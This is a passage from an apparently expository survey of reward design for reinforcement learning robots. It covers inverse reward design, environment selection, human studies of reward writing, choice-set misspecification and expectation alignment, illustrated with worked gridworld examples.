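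The designer can write a reward for the new environment alone, as in independent design, or one that works in all the environments so far. In the second case, He and Dragan treat each new reward as independent of the earlier ones. This is a strong assumption, because the designer usually revises her last reward and the robot counts the old environments again in every round.

She can also add a feature when a new environment shows that one is missing. The robot then has to include the new feature and recalculate its beliefs from all her earlier rewards.

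He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The robot could choose from about 274,000 arrangements of these obstacles but considered only 64 at a time. Each proposal took about four minutes, even though the robot looked only one round ahead and assumed that the designer would reply with the true reward.

With simulated designers, this led to lower regret than proposing random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

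The researchers then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who wrote rewards for their own preferred driving style over four rounds. There was no known true reward to compare against, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the road. Rewards written with environments chosen by information gain led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also watched how their current reward behaved in each proposed environment, and their ratings suggested that choosing environments by information gain exposed more failures than choosing crowded ones.

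This evidence is encouraging but limited. The paper reports 36 reward designs in total, too few for all 14 experts to have completed even one set of four rounds, so it is unclear how many people each comparison involved.

Some of the failures the experts rated worst, such as narrowly missing another vehicle, broke none of the seven rules. A developer who searched only for rule violations would have overlooked them.

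The robot can propose only environments that its simulator can generate. According to He and Dragan, their method works best when these environments include everything the robot will meet after deployment. If Rob's simulator has no lava, he will never propose a map with lava. Alice no longer has to think of every difficult map herself, but whoever builds the simulator has to include everything that could make a map difficult.

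### Later methods

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) also choose environments by information gain, but they ask for demonstrations instead of written rewards. Their learner first cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the most informative environment each time.

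They prove that after this warm-up, the largest loss in any available environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In a new environment, parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal can cause additional error, as in the lava problem, and no number of demonstrations removes it. The results assume a linear reward and an expert who is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness.

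The tests used sets of 100 random mazes and demonstrations from a simulated expert. A version that skipped the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100, although the guarantee doesn't cover this version. The learner often picked mazes where the expert could not reach any of the goals. These mazes were informative because the expert wandered at random in them, which showed that all the ordinary squares were worth the same.

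Choosing environments carefully matters most when some are redundant and others unusual. In a separate test on randomly generated tasks of this kind, the worst-case loss across 1,000 new environments was about 36% lower with the version without a warm-up than with cycling. When the training environments all differed from one another about equally, the loss was only about 9% lower.

Language models can also write the candidate rewards. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a model writes six reward functions as code, and the system trains an agent on each. A person watches videos of the six agents and picks the best and the worst, and the model uses these choices to write six more. In tests with simulated preferences, ICPL needed less than a thirtieth as many comparisons as standard methods that learn a reward from preferences alone. Yu and colleagues also report successful trials with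 real people, including one that trained a simulated humanoid to jump.

The person's task resembles a discrete query in active IRD, but ICPL doesn't choose its options by information gain or keep a probability for each possible true reward. It can therefore find a reward that works well in training without recording what remains uncertain outside training. Such systems have been hard to compare because researchers tested them under different conditions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) evaluates several on the same benchmark and finds that combining a few simple design choices works better than the earlier methods it tested.

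### What the designer has to do

| Method | Designer's task | What the system chooses | Designers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent design (Ratner and colleagues) | Write a reward for each environment | Nothing | 30 and 60 online participants in the main studies |
| Active IRD (Mindermann and colleagues) | Pick a reward from a list, or set a few weights | The list, or the other weights | Simulated only |
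| Assisted design (He and Dragan) | Write or revise a reward for each proposed environment | The environment | Simulated, then 14 robotics experts |
| Active IRL (Villin and colleagues) | Demonstrate the task | The environment | Simulated only |
| ICPL (Yu and colleagues) | Pick the best and worst of six videos | The rewards behind the videos | Simulated, then real people |

Writing a reward takes the most effort but can provide a lot of evidence at once. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six of them could see a score for how well their reward agreed with an expert's preferences between pairs of trajectories. Those six still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the other five, but their final rewards worked better. Agents trained on them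 landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group's rewards, though both groups were very small.

Picking from a list is less work, but people may not answer as reliably as the simulated designers did. An earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), asked 11 practitioners to choose between two written rewards for a small grid task. They had a ranked set of example trajectories but could not see how an agent trained on either reward would behave. They picked the better reward 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. When they were given the agreement score, they were right at least 93% of the time.

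If Alice answered Rob's question about lava correctly only 65% of the time, he would gain about 0.07 bits from her answer instead of 0.87, and he would need to ask many more questions. At 95%, he would gain 0.71 bits. Mindermann and colleagues intend the designer to look at the behaviour each reward produces, which should make her more reliable than people who see only the weights. Nobody in these studies measured how much more reliable it makes her, and the choice between asking a few hard questions and many easy ones depends on that.

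## How people write rewards, and what follows when the robot misjudges them

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer's mistakes are random and that large ones are exponentially rarer than small ones. The robot also has to know which environment she was writing for, how each reward would have made it behave there, and which other rewards she could have written. Studies of people writing rewards support only some of these assumptions.

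### Designing by trial and error

An agent that earns a reward only for finishing a task can learn slowly, so designers tend to also reward progress along the way. They train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward values. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

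The researchers then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, design a reward for a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. The game puts food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The reward is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each participant had about an hour to choose these numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings.

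Booth and colleagues called a reward valid for a layout if an agent that planned with it did as well as one that planned with the true aim. Of the 30 experts, 25 had submitted a reward that was valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 had submitted one that was valid when they were in opposite corners. One of the rewards that failed gave 0.5 points for every step spent hungry but not thirsty. With the food far away, the agent earned the most points by staying at the water and never eating.

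Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, because many of the rewards worked in some environments but not in others. However, the task asked for a reward that worked in all 12 layouts. If a robot treated all 12 as the training environment, it would assume that the reward was nearly optimal even in the layouts where it failed. To avoid this mistake, it would need to know which layouts the expert had seen. The game drew a new layout for each agent, and four of the 12 put the food and water in opposite corners, so an expert who trained only the required three agents had about a 30% chance of seeing none of those four.

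The validity test was also strict. It counted any reward that led to slightly worse performance as invalid, although inverse reward design only needs the reward to be nearly optimal.

### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

A designer who judges a reward by training an agent sees what that agent learned, which may differ from what a perfect planner would do. Booth and colleagues tested how much this matters by training agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They used one simple algorithm, Q-learning, varied its learning rate and discount factor, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents achieved the true aim during training.

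The rankings were barely correlated. The highest correlation between two settings was 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent between 87,000 and 102,000 steps of training not hungry when the discount factor was 0.8, but only between 5,000 and 20,000 when it was 0.99. These totals reflect how quickly an agent learns as well as what it ends up doing, so a low total doesn't mean the reward describes the wrong task.

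The experts' own rewards showed a similar pattern. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had tried another reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case the rejected reward scored 138,092 and the final one 1,031. The researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. But overfitting would require the final reward to have done better in the expert's own setup, and the comparison doesn't show this because it replaced each expert's algorithm with standard ones.

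Rob's difficulty is working out what behaviour Alice saw when she settled on her reward. If he assumes she was watching a perfect planner, but she was watching a half-trained agent, he will think she approved of behaviour she never saw. Alice could prevent this by telling him which algorithm and settings she used.

### Judging one moment at a time

Most of the experts (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good it is to be in each state. One of them reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that quenching thirst is better than satisfying hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty is worst. Under the resulting reward, the agent's best strategy was to drink water indefinitely. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that an agent adds up its rewards over time, and Booth and colleagues think overlooking this was the main cause of the invalid rewards.

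Alice could easily make the same mistake. Suppose she thinks dirt paths are good places for Rob to be, so she gives 1 point for each step on dirt and 10 for reaching the target, which ends the task. The target is eight dirt squares away, and Rob has 50 steps.

Going to the target: 8 + 10 = 18

Pacing up and down the path: 50

Rob paces. If Alice sees this, she will change the reward. But if she doesn't test it and Rob uses inverse reward design, he will take the pacing as evidence of what she wants. Suppose he considers two candidates, one in which a step on dirt is worth 1 to her and another in which it is worth −1. Under the second, going to the target is worth 2 and pacing is worth −50. At β = 1, the chance that she would write a reward that leads to pacing instead of one that leads to the target is then about 1 in 10²², so Rob becomes practically certain of the first candidate. Because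 the formula makes larger mistakes less likely, a larger mistake makes Rob more confident that Alice wanted the behavior it produces.

Nearly all the experts (97%) also practised reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide the agent towards a solution, even though every algorithm available to them could learn from the true aim alone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes shaping as rewarding means as well as ends, usually to speed up learning.

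Under inverse reward design, Rob ignores shaping that doesn't change his behaviour in training, such as a small bonus for passing a signpost on the best route. If the bonus draws him away from that route, he concludes that Alice wants the detour.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Researchers also make these mistakes in published work. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely with help from those papers' authors. They used eight checks but could not apply all of them to every paper.

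| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include advice on how to drive, rather than measuring only outcomes? | 13 of 19 clearly did |
| Does it rank trajectories as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept only reasonable risks? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Does the agent exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | All 10 did, in the reviewers' judgement |
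| Does it count the same outcome twice? | Not counted |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 whose designers described their process |
| Does the paper describe the task fully? | Only 1 of 10 did |

The advice in these rewards included staying in the centre of the lane and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes usually encourages sensible driving, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

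Knox and colleagues tested how rewards rank trajectories by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a crash, and the trip is 10 km long. Staying parked is worth 0 and the crash is worth 5 − 100 = −95, so the reward correctly ranks staying parked higher. If the crash penalty were less than 5 points, the reward would rank the crash higher.

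A reward can pass this test and still allow too much risk. In the example, 9.5 successful trips make up for one crash. The car covers 95 km on those trips and 5 km before the crash, so the reward favors driving for any car that goes more than 100 km between crashes. Even the strictest of the nine rewards on safety scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

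A realistic crash penalty might teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues say the designer could avoid this by starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

A robot that used inverse reward design wouldn't necessarily take these crash penalties literally. If the best policy in the training environment never crashes, whether the penalty is small or large, the robot remains as unsure about crashes as Rob was about lava. But if the robot assumed that the designers had watched agents crash often and kept the reward anyway, it would infer that they can tolerate crashes.

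The checks have not led to a standard procedure. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other framework for validating driving rewards, and considers some of the checks impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving. It suggests starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic scenarios.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between two written rewards, using rewards that people had designed for Hungry Thirsty and modified versions of some of them. Without help, the practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time on average, but they differed widely. Three were right every time, while six did worse without the agreement score than with it, despite taking longer. A single value of β would therefore overestimate some designers and underestimate others.

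The later lunar lander study suggests an even wider spread. Muslimani and colleagues report a landing rate of 20% for the unaided group, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people in the group, these figures are possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The participants could not train an agent before submitting their rewards, so this shows how well people can predict what a reward will do without testing it. The noisy-rational model assumes that a designer can make this prediction, since she has to know which of her options is better.

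Language models now do much of the trial and error in reward design, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems that work this way. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and judged whether they behaved naturally, meaning as the two would have expected from the task. On a benchmark with simulated humanoids, nine of 67 agents trained to walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also programmed a humanoid to hop facing backwards and to rock in place, and it earned a comparable reward. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

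Two raters are too few for precise estimates, but the scripted hopping shows that the benchmark's reward has a loophole. The loophole is also a problem for inverse reward design, because some of these systems keep whichever reward leads to the highest benchmark score. From that reward, Rob could infer what the benchmark measures, but not what Alice would have wanted if she had watched the video.

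### Treating every kind of evidence as a choice

The framework of Jeon and colleagues, reward-rational choice, makes it easier to see where an inference can go wrong. It adds a grounding function ψ to the noisy-rational formula. This function translates each option in the choice set C into the robot behaviour it stands for, because a reward can score behaviour but not, for example, a sentence or the press of a button:

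P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

Suppose Alice switches Rob off. Pressing the button stands for the trajectory in which Rob stops where he is, and doing nothing stands for the one he was about to complete, so Rob can conclude that she preferred the trajectory in which he stops. Likewise, when Alice writes a proxy reward, each proxy she could have written stands for the behaviour it would have produced in the training environment.

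Rob has to guess β, ψ and C, and he can be wrong about each. If Alice tuned her reward to a learning algorithm Rob doesn't know about, his ψ is wrong. If the off switch was out of her reach, his C is wrong, and he will take her failure to press it as approval.

### When the robot is wrong about the options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when C is wrong. In its example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheap, looks dull and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

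If a person chooses an option that the robot assumed was unavailable to her, the robot can detect that its set of options is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues therefore considered only errors that the robot can't detect this way. They sorted these errors by how the robot's set overlaps with the person's actual set, and by whether the best option across both sets was available to her.

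The experiments tested each kind of error on four simulated grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among her options, and the robot inferred a reward from it but assumed she had a different set of options. Regret is how much worse the robot then did than one that knew her real options, so a negative value means the error helped. Each average covers 24 cases.

| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
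|---|---|---|
| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of hers and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of hers and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of hers and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of hers and some others | No | 2.059 |

Errors did little harm on average as long as the person could choose the best option. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person chooses the same option from either set and any pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles reversed. Swapping the two sets then turns a loss into an equal gain, which is why the first two rows of the table mirror each other.

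A wrong assumption about how a person chose can help a robot learn what she prefers. Suppose a shopper sees only two packets and buys the better one, which also happens to be the best of the ten in the shop. A robot that thinks she compared all ten will conclude that she prefers this one to the other nine. That conclusion is right even though she compared only two, so the robot learns more about her than it would have from her actual choice. By the theorem, such gains and losses balance only on average, so any particular error can still be harmful.

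The result does not hold when the person could not choose the best option. In the worst case, she had two poor routes to choose from and took the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot assumed she had chosen from a set that included this route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the worse route she had rejected. Her choice therefore looked to the robot like the worst option, and it inferred that she wanted long routes with plenty of lava. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the average of 2.059 comes from a few bad cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7.

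Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic bias, in which the person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the route and considered only routes that finished there. This ruled out a route that avoided the lava altogether. The robot's assumption was wrong about only that one route, but the error led to a regret of 0.67.

All these tests used simulated people, and most of the sets were random. The tests used demonstrations rather than written rewards, but inverse reward design relies on the same formula.

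### Changing the set of possible proxies

Suppose Alice's training map has three routes to the target, and a dirt square is worth −1 to her. Rob thinks a grass square is equally likely to be worth −3 or 0 to her.

| Route | Squares | Value if grass is −3 | Value if grass is 0 | Grass weight in a proxy that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 5 dirt | −5 | −5 | −3 |
| Lawn | 2 dirt, 2 grass | −8 | −2 | −1 |
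| Meadow | 1 dirt, 4 grass | −13 | −1 | 0 |

Alice does dislike grass, at −3 a square. If she considers all three proxies, she will probably write −3. But suppose she works by trial and error. She tries 0, sees Rob cross the meadow, changes the weight to −1, sees him cut across the lawn instead, and stops there. She has chosen the better of the two proxies she tried. What Rob concludes depends on which proxies he thinks she considered. At β = 1:

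| Proxies Alice considered | Proxies Rob thinks she considered | Proxy she writes | Rob's belief that she dislikes grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 0 | −3, −1, 0 | −3 | 98.6% |
| −3, −1, 0 | −3, −1 | −3 | 95.3% |
| −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1 | 79% |
| −1, 0 | −3, −1, 0 | −1 | 15% |
| −1, 0 | −3, −1 | −1 | 4.7% |

Rob's error makes little difference when Alice can choose the best proxy. If she never considers that proxy, the same choice by her can leave him either 79% sure that she dislikes grass or 95% sure that she doesn't. In the last row, he thinks she rejected the path in favour of the lawn, although she never considered the path.

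Real designers try only a few proxies, like the Alice who tried two. The experts who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty tried 4.1 on average, while a robot that uses inverse reward design may assume that they compared billions. When the best proxy was not among those they tried, the robot will infer that they deliberately rejected better ones than the one they chose.

Both approximations in the original method can make this error. The one based on inverse reinforcement learning compares Alice's route with every other route on the map, so it gives 15% here whichever proxies she tried. In the sampling approximation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include an extra term, which amounts to assuming that Alice could have written her true reward. Even if Rob sampled exactly the two proxies she tried, this term would reduce his belief that she dislikes grass from 79% to 23%.

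### How Rob can protect himself

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few. This helps Rob a little, raising the figure from 4.7% to 15%, but he still believes the opposite of the truth.

He could also trust Alice less. With β = 0.25, the last row of the table rises from 4.7% to 32%, but the first row, where he was right about her options, falls from 98.6% to 78%. Trusting her more is dangerous when he is wrong about her options, because at β = 2 the last row falls to 0.25%. More evidence of the same kind has the same effect. If she repeats the process on a second map like this one and he makes the same wrong assumption, his belief falls to 0.25%.

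Worst-case planning protects Rob only if his sample includes the true reward. If he assigns the true reward a probability of 4.7%, a sample of 100 rewards would omit it less than 1% of the time, but at a probability of 0.25%, the sample would omit it 78% of the time.

If Rob is unsure which proxies Alice considered, he can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose he thinks she compared either −1 with 0 or −3 with −1, and that the two are equally likely. After seeing her proxy, he is 46% sure that she dislikes grass, close to the 50% he started with. He has learnt almost nothing, but he hasn't been misled, and he has a reason to ask her.

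A log of every reward Alice tried, and the behaviour she saw each time, would be more useful. Rob would know most of her real options and wouldn't have to guess how her learning algorithm had behaved. Active inverse reward design gets a similar benefit by giving the designer a short list to choose from. Neither is a complete solution, since a designer may overlook an option on a list, just as the shopper overlooked the cheap peanuts.

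None of this helps much if the reward fails in the training environment and Alice doesn't notice. Five of the 30 experts submitted rewards that were invalid even in the easier layouts, and the robot would assume they wanted those failures. Someone has to find such errors before the robot starts inferring what the designer wants. Checking whether a reward ranks a crash above a parked car takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Mistaken beliefs about how the task works are harder to find by comparing trajectories, because a designer who holds them may also be wrong about which trajectories to compare.

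## Expectation alignment: when human and robot understand the task differently

In the footbridge example, Alice's reward sends Rob through the flower bed because she wrongly believes the bridge can hold him. In *Expectation Alignment* (2024), Mechergui and Sreedharan propose a framework for such cases. They assume that a designer has an outcome in mind and writes a reward that she thinks will produce it. Rob should therefore work out what Alice expected to happen and find a way to achieve it that actually works.

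### Two models of one task

The robot model is Rob's representation of everything in the MDP except the reward. The human model is Alice's beliefs about those same parts of the MDP, including what Rob can do. For simplicity, both models have the same states and starting state, but their actions, transition probabilities and discount factors can differ.

Suppose there are three routes from Alice's gate to the target. Reaching the target is worth 10, each bridge or road square −1 and each flower square −1.2. Ignoring the discount factor, the routes are worth:

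| Route | Squares on the way | Value under Alice's reward | Value if a flower square is −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1 bridge | 9 | 9 |
| Flowers | 2 flower | 7.6 | 0 |
| Road | 3 road | 7 | 7 |

In the human model, all three routes work, so Alice expects Rob to take the bridge. In the robot model, driving onto the bridge lands him in the stream, so the best remaining route is through the flowers.

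### Describing what Alice expects

Mechergui and Sreedharan describe expectations in terms of occupancy frequency, which measures how much time a policy spends in each state. To calculate it, Rob takes the probability of being in the state at each step, discounts later steps, and adds up the results. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bridge route gives:

Gate: 1

Bridge: 0.9

Target: 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + … = 8.1

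The target has the highest frequency because Rob stays there once he arrives. The three frequencies add up to 10, so dividing each by 10 gives the share of discounted time he spends in that state. If the reward depends only on the state, the value of the policy is the sum of each state's original frequency times its reward.

An expectation consists of a set of states, a comparison sign and a number between 0 and 1. The expectation set is the full list of these conditions. Alice's might include:

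- flower squares, = 0, so Rob must never enter the flower bed
- target, > 0, so he must have some chance of reaching the target
- grass squares, ≤ 0.1, so he may spend at most a tenth of his discounted time on grass

Mechergui and Sreedharan use such numbers because many kinds of expectation fit this form, though they don't think people have the numbers in their heads. Even an expectation about the order of events fits if the states record what has already happened, as they would for the delivery robot that has to remember its last stop.

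Alice could give Rob this list instead of a reward, but it might be very long, whereas a reward can be a few lines of code. She might also leave out states that she thinks Rob could never reach.

### What counts as a misspecified reward

A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that Alice thinks Rob might choose would meet all her expectations in the human model. Alice's reward is human-sufficient because she thinks Rob will take the bridge, avoid the flowers and reach the target.

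A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the robot model fails to meet an expectation in that model. Alice's reward is misspecified because the optimal policy goes through the flowers.

A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets every expectation in the robot model. The road route meets them all, although it isn't optimal under the reward Alice wrote and isn't the route she had in mind.

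These definitions don't include a true reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the idea doesn't make sense in this setting, because the reward Alice wrote already produces exactly what she wants in the world she believes in. In the bridge example, though, a single reward would work in both models. If Alice had given each flower square −5, Rob would take the bridge in the human model and the road in the robot model.

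### The two-switch example

Mechergui and Sreedharan use another example to show that such a reward may not exist. A robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing more after reaching either. The human supervisor is mistaken about which switch leads to which state.

| Switch | Where it leads in the human model | Where it leads in the robot model |
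|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Switch 2 | Unsafe | Safe |

The supervisor wants the robot to reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one. A reward looks right to her only if it makes the robot press switch 1, but pressing switch 1 leads to the unsafe state. A reward that makes the robot press switch 2 would work, but she would reject it.

They use this example to prove Theorem 1, that for some combinations of human model, robot model and expectation set, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. They conclude that no single reward can be the true one in both models.

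The argument works if the reward can depend only on which switch the robot presses. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for pressing switches 1 and 2. The supervisor needs r₁ > r₂, while the robot needs r₂ > r₁. Making them equal doesn't help, because pressing switch 1 is then still one of the robot's optimal policies.

But a reward could also depend on where the robot ends up. If the robot earns 1 point in the safe state and 0 in the unsafe one, the best choice is switch 1 in the human model and switch 2 in the robot model. The supervisor would approve of this reward, and the robot would do what she wants.

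The example excludes this reward only because of a technicality. Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to state-action pairs, and the end states have no actions, so they can't have rewards. But they also define a state's occupancy frequency by summing over the actions taken in it. An end state without actions has a frequency of 0, so no policy could meet the expectation of visiting the safe state, even in the human model. The usual solution is to give each end state a single "wait" action. The reward can then give 1 point for waiting in the safe state, so the example no longer proves the theorem.

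An earlier version of the paper, *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024), attaches rewards to states and sketches a different proof. The human wants the robot to visit at least one of several states. In the human model, the robot could slip into a forbidden state when heading for some of them, while in the robot model this could happen when heading for the others. A reward that values all the desired states equally and heavily penalises the forbidden one would send the robot to a safe desired state in either model. The appendix proves the propositions behind the paper's algorithm but not this theorem.

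### A case where no single reward works

The theorem is still true, because a different example proves it. Suppose Alice wants Rob to have some chance of visiting each of two neighbours, one to the east and one to the west. Rob picks one of two programs and stays wherever it takes him.

| Program | Where it leads in the human model | Where it leads in the robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | East or west, by coin toss | Always west |
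| Program 2 | Always east | East or west, by coin toss |

Let b₁ and b₂ be the rewards for running each program, and let e and w be the total discounted rewards for ending up east and west. Program 1 has to be better in the human model, and program 2 has to be better in the robot model:

Human model: b₁ + (e + w)/2 > b₂ + e, so b₁ − b₂ > (e − w)/2

Robot model: b₂ + (e + w)/2 > b₁ + w, so b₁ − b₂ < (e − w)/2

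No numbers satisfy both conditions. A reward that depended on both the program and its result would still work, such as 1 point whenever program 1 leads east or program 2 leads west. But Alice would have no reason to write such a rule unless she already knew how the two models differ.

This conflict arises because Alice has two goals. If she had one goal state and any number of forbidden states, a single reward would work in both models as long as her expectations were achievable in each. It would give 1 point per step at the goal, 0 elsewhere, and a penalty for forbidden states so large that no amount of time at the goal could make up for even the smallest possible chance of entering one. Every optimal policy would then avoid the forbidden states and reach the goal.

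### What remains of the case against inverse reward design

Mechergui and Sreedharan say the theorem rules out methods like inverse reward design, which look for one reward that fits both the intended and the actual environment. That claim is too strong, because many tasks, including the bridge example, have such a reward.

They are right that inverse reward design can go badly wrong if it ignores the human model. Suppose Rob thinks a flower square is equally likely to be worth −1.2 or −5 to Alice, and that she could have written either number. At β = 1, his conclusion depends on which model he uses to work out what each proxy would have made him do:

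| Model Rob uses | Route if she writes −1.2 | Route if she writes −5 | Belief that a flower square is worth −5, after she writes −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot model | Flowers | Road | 0.1% |
| Human model | Bridge | Bridge | 50% |

If Rob uses his own model, he assumes that Alice expected him to drive through the flowers and was happy with that. If he uses Alice's model instead, he sees that either proxy would have sent him over the bridge, so he learns nothing about the flowers from her choice and is as unsure about them as he was about lava. A worst-case planner would then take the road, because the road is worth 7 under either candidate and the flowers could be worth as little as 0.

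Inverse reward design can therefore handle the bridge if Rob treats the human model as the training environment. He needs to know which environment the designer had in mind, but the formula doesn't require that environment to be real. Finding out what Alice believes may be difficult, but the algorithm for expectation alignment also needs this information.

For some combinations of goals and mistaken beliefs, no reward of the usual form works in both the human's model and the robot's, so inverse reward design has no correct reward to find. Expectations carry over between the models without this problem, although the robot may still be unable to meet them.

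### Finding states that might matter

Sreedharan and Mechergui develop an algorithm for a simple version of the problem. Alice has some forbidden states, which Rob must never visit, and some goal states, which he must have a chance of visiting. She expects him to follow an optimal policy in the human model, and her reward is human-sufficient. Rob knows her reward and the human model, but not which states are forbidden or which are goals.

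Rob can rule out many possibilities. If an optimal policy in the human model visits a state, that state cannot be forbidden, because Alice would have noticed the problem and written a different reward. If an optimal policy skips a state, that state cannot be a goal. This leaves two lists of candidates:

- Possibly forbidden: states that no optimal policy visits
- Possibly required: states that every optimal policy visits

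In the bridge example, the only optimal route in the human model goes over the bridge. The gate, the bridge and the target are possibly required, while the flowers, the road and the stream are possibly forbidden. These lists contain everything Alice cares about, but also states that don't matter to her, such as the road.

Rob could not get these lists just by looking for high and low rewards, because designers often reward progress as well as the goal itself, and they may give no reward for something they take for granted.

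Rob builds the lists with linear programs, which find the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear conditions. Occupancy frequencies suit this method because the total reward is a weighted sum of them. The rules of the task are also linear, because the frequency of each state equals the discounted flow into it from other states, plus 1 if it is the starting state.

Rob first calculates the highest total reward possible in the human model. Then, for each state, he solves two more programs that consider only policies with that total reward. One looks for the policy that visits the state the most, and if even that policy never visits it, the state is possibly forbidden. The other looks for a policy that never visits the state, and if none exists, the state is possibly required.

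The main text misprints the condition that limits the search to optimal policies. It sets the frequency of the starting state equal to the highest total reward, whereas the proofs in the appendix correctly set the policy's total reward equal to the highest total reward.

### Asking until a plan fits

Rob now switches to the robot model and looks for a policy that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possibly required state. If he finds such a policy, it must meet Alice's expectations, so he doesn't need to ask her anything. Otherwise, another linear program finds the policy that breaks these conditions by the smallest total amount, and he asks Alice about each state where it breaks a condition.

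In the bridge example, no policy can meet all the conditions, because Rob cannot use the bridge. Suppose a required state counts as visited only if its occupancy frequency is at least 0.01. Always driving through the flowers would break the conditions by about 1.72 in total, 0.01 for missing the bridge and 1.71 for the time spent among the flowers. Staying at the gate would break them by only 0.02, for missing both the bridge and the target. The program can do better still by letting Rob choose at random. If he goes through the flowers with a probability of about 0.14% and otherwise stays at the gate, he visits the target just often enough, and the total falls to about 0.012. The questions go as follows:

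1. The best compromise occasionally goes through the flowers and never uses the bridge. Rob asks whether he has to use the bridge and whether the two flower squares are forbidden. Alice says that he doesn't need the bridge but must stay out of the flowers.
2. The best compromise now occasionally follows the road instead. He asks whether its three squares are forbidden, and she says no.
3. The road route now meets all the remaining conditions, so he can take it.

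Rob has asked six questions. He didn't ask about the stream because none of his plans involved driving into it. If Alice had also forbidden the road, he would have found that he could not meet her expectations.

The algorithm must also make sure that Rob reaches the target, and here the published formula contains a more serious error. For each possibly required state, the condition is:

x + d ≥ 0

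Here x is the state's occupancy frequency and d is the amount by which the policy breaks the condition. Neither number can be negative, so every policy satisfies the condition with d = 0. Rob could stay at the gate forever, and the program would treat this as a perfect plan. Every policy also satisfies x ≥ 0, the condition for states that Alice has confirmed as goals.

Replacing 0 with a small positive threshold, such as the 0.01 in the example, would fix the error and is presumably what the researchers intended. But a threshold of 0.01 would wrongly reject a policy that passes through a goal state once, after 50 steps, because its frequency there is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

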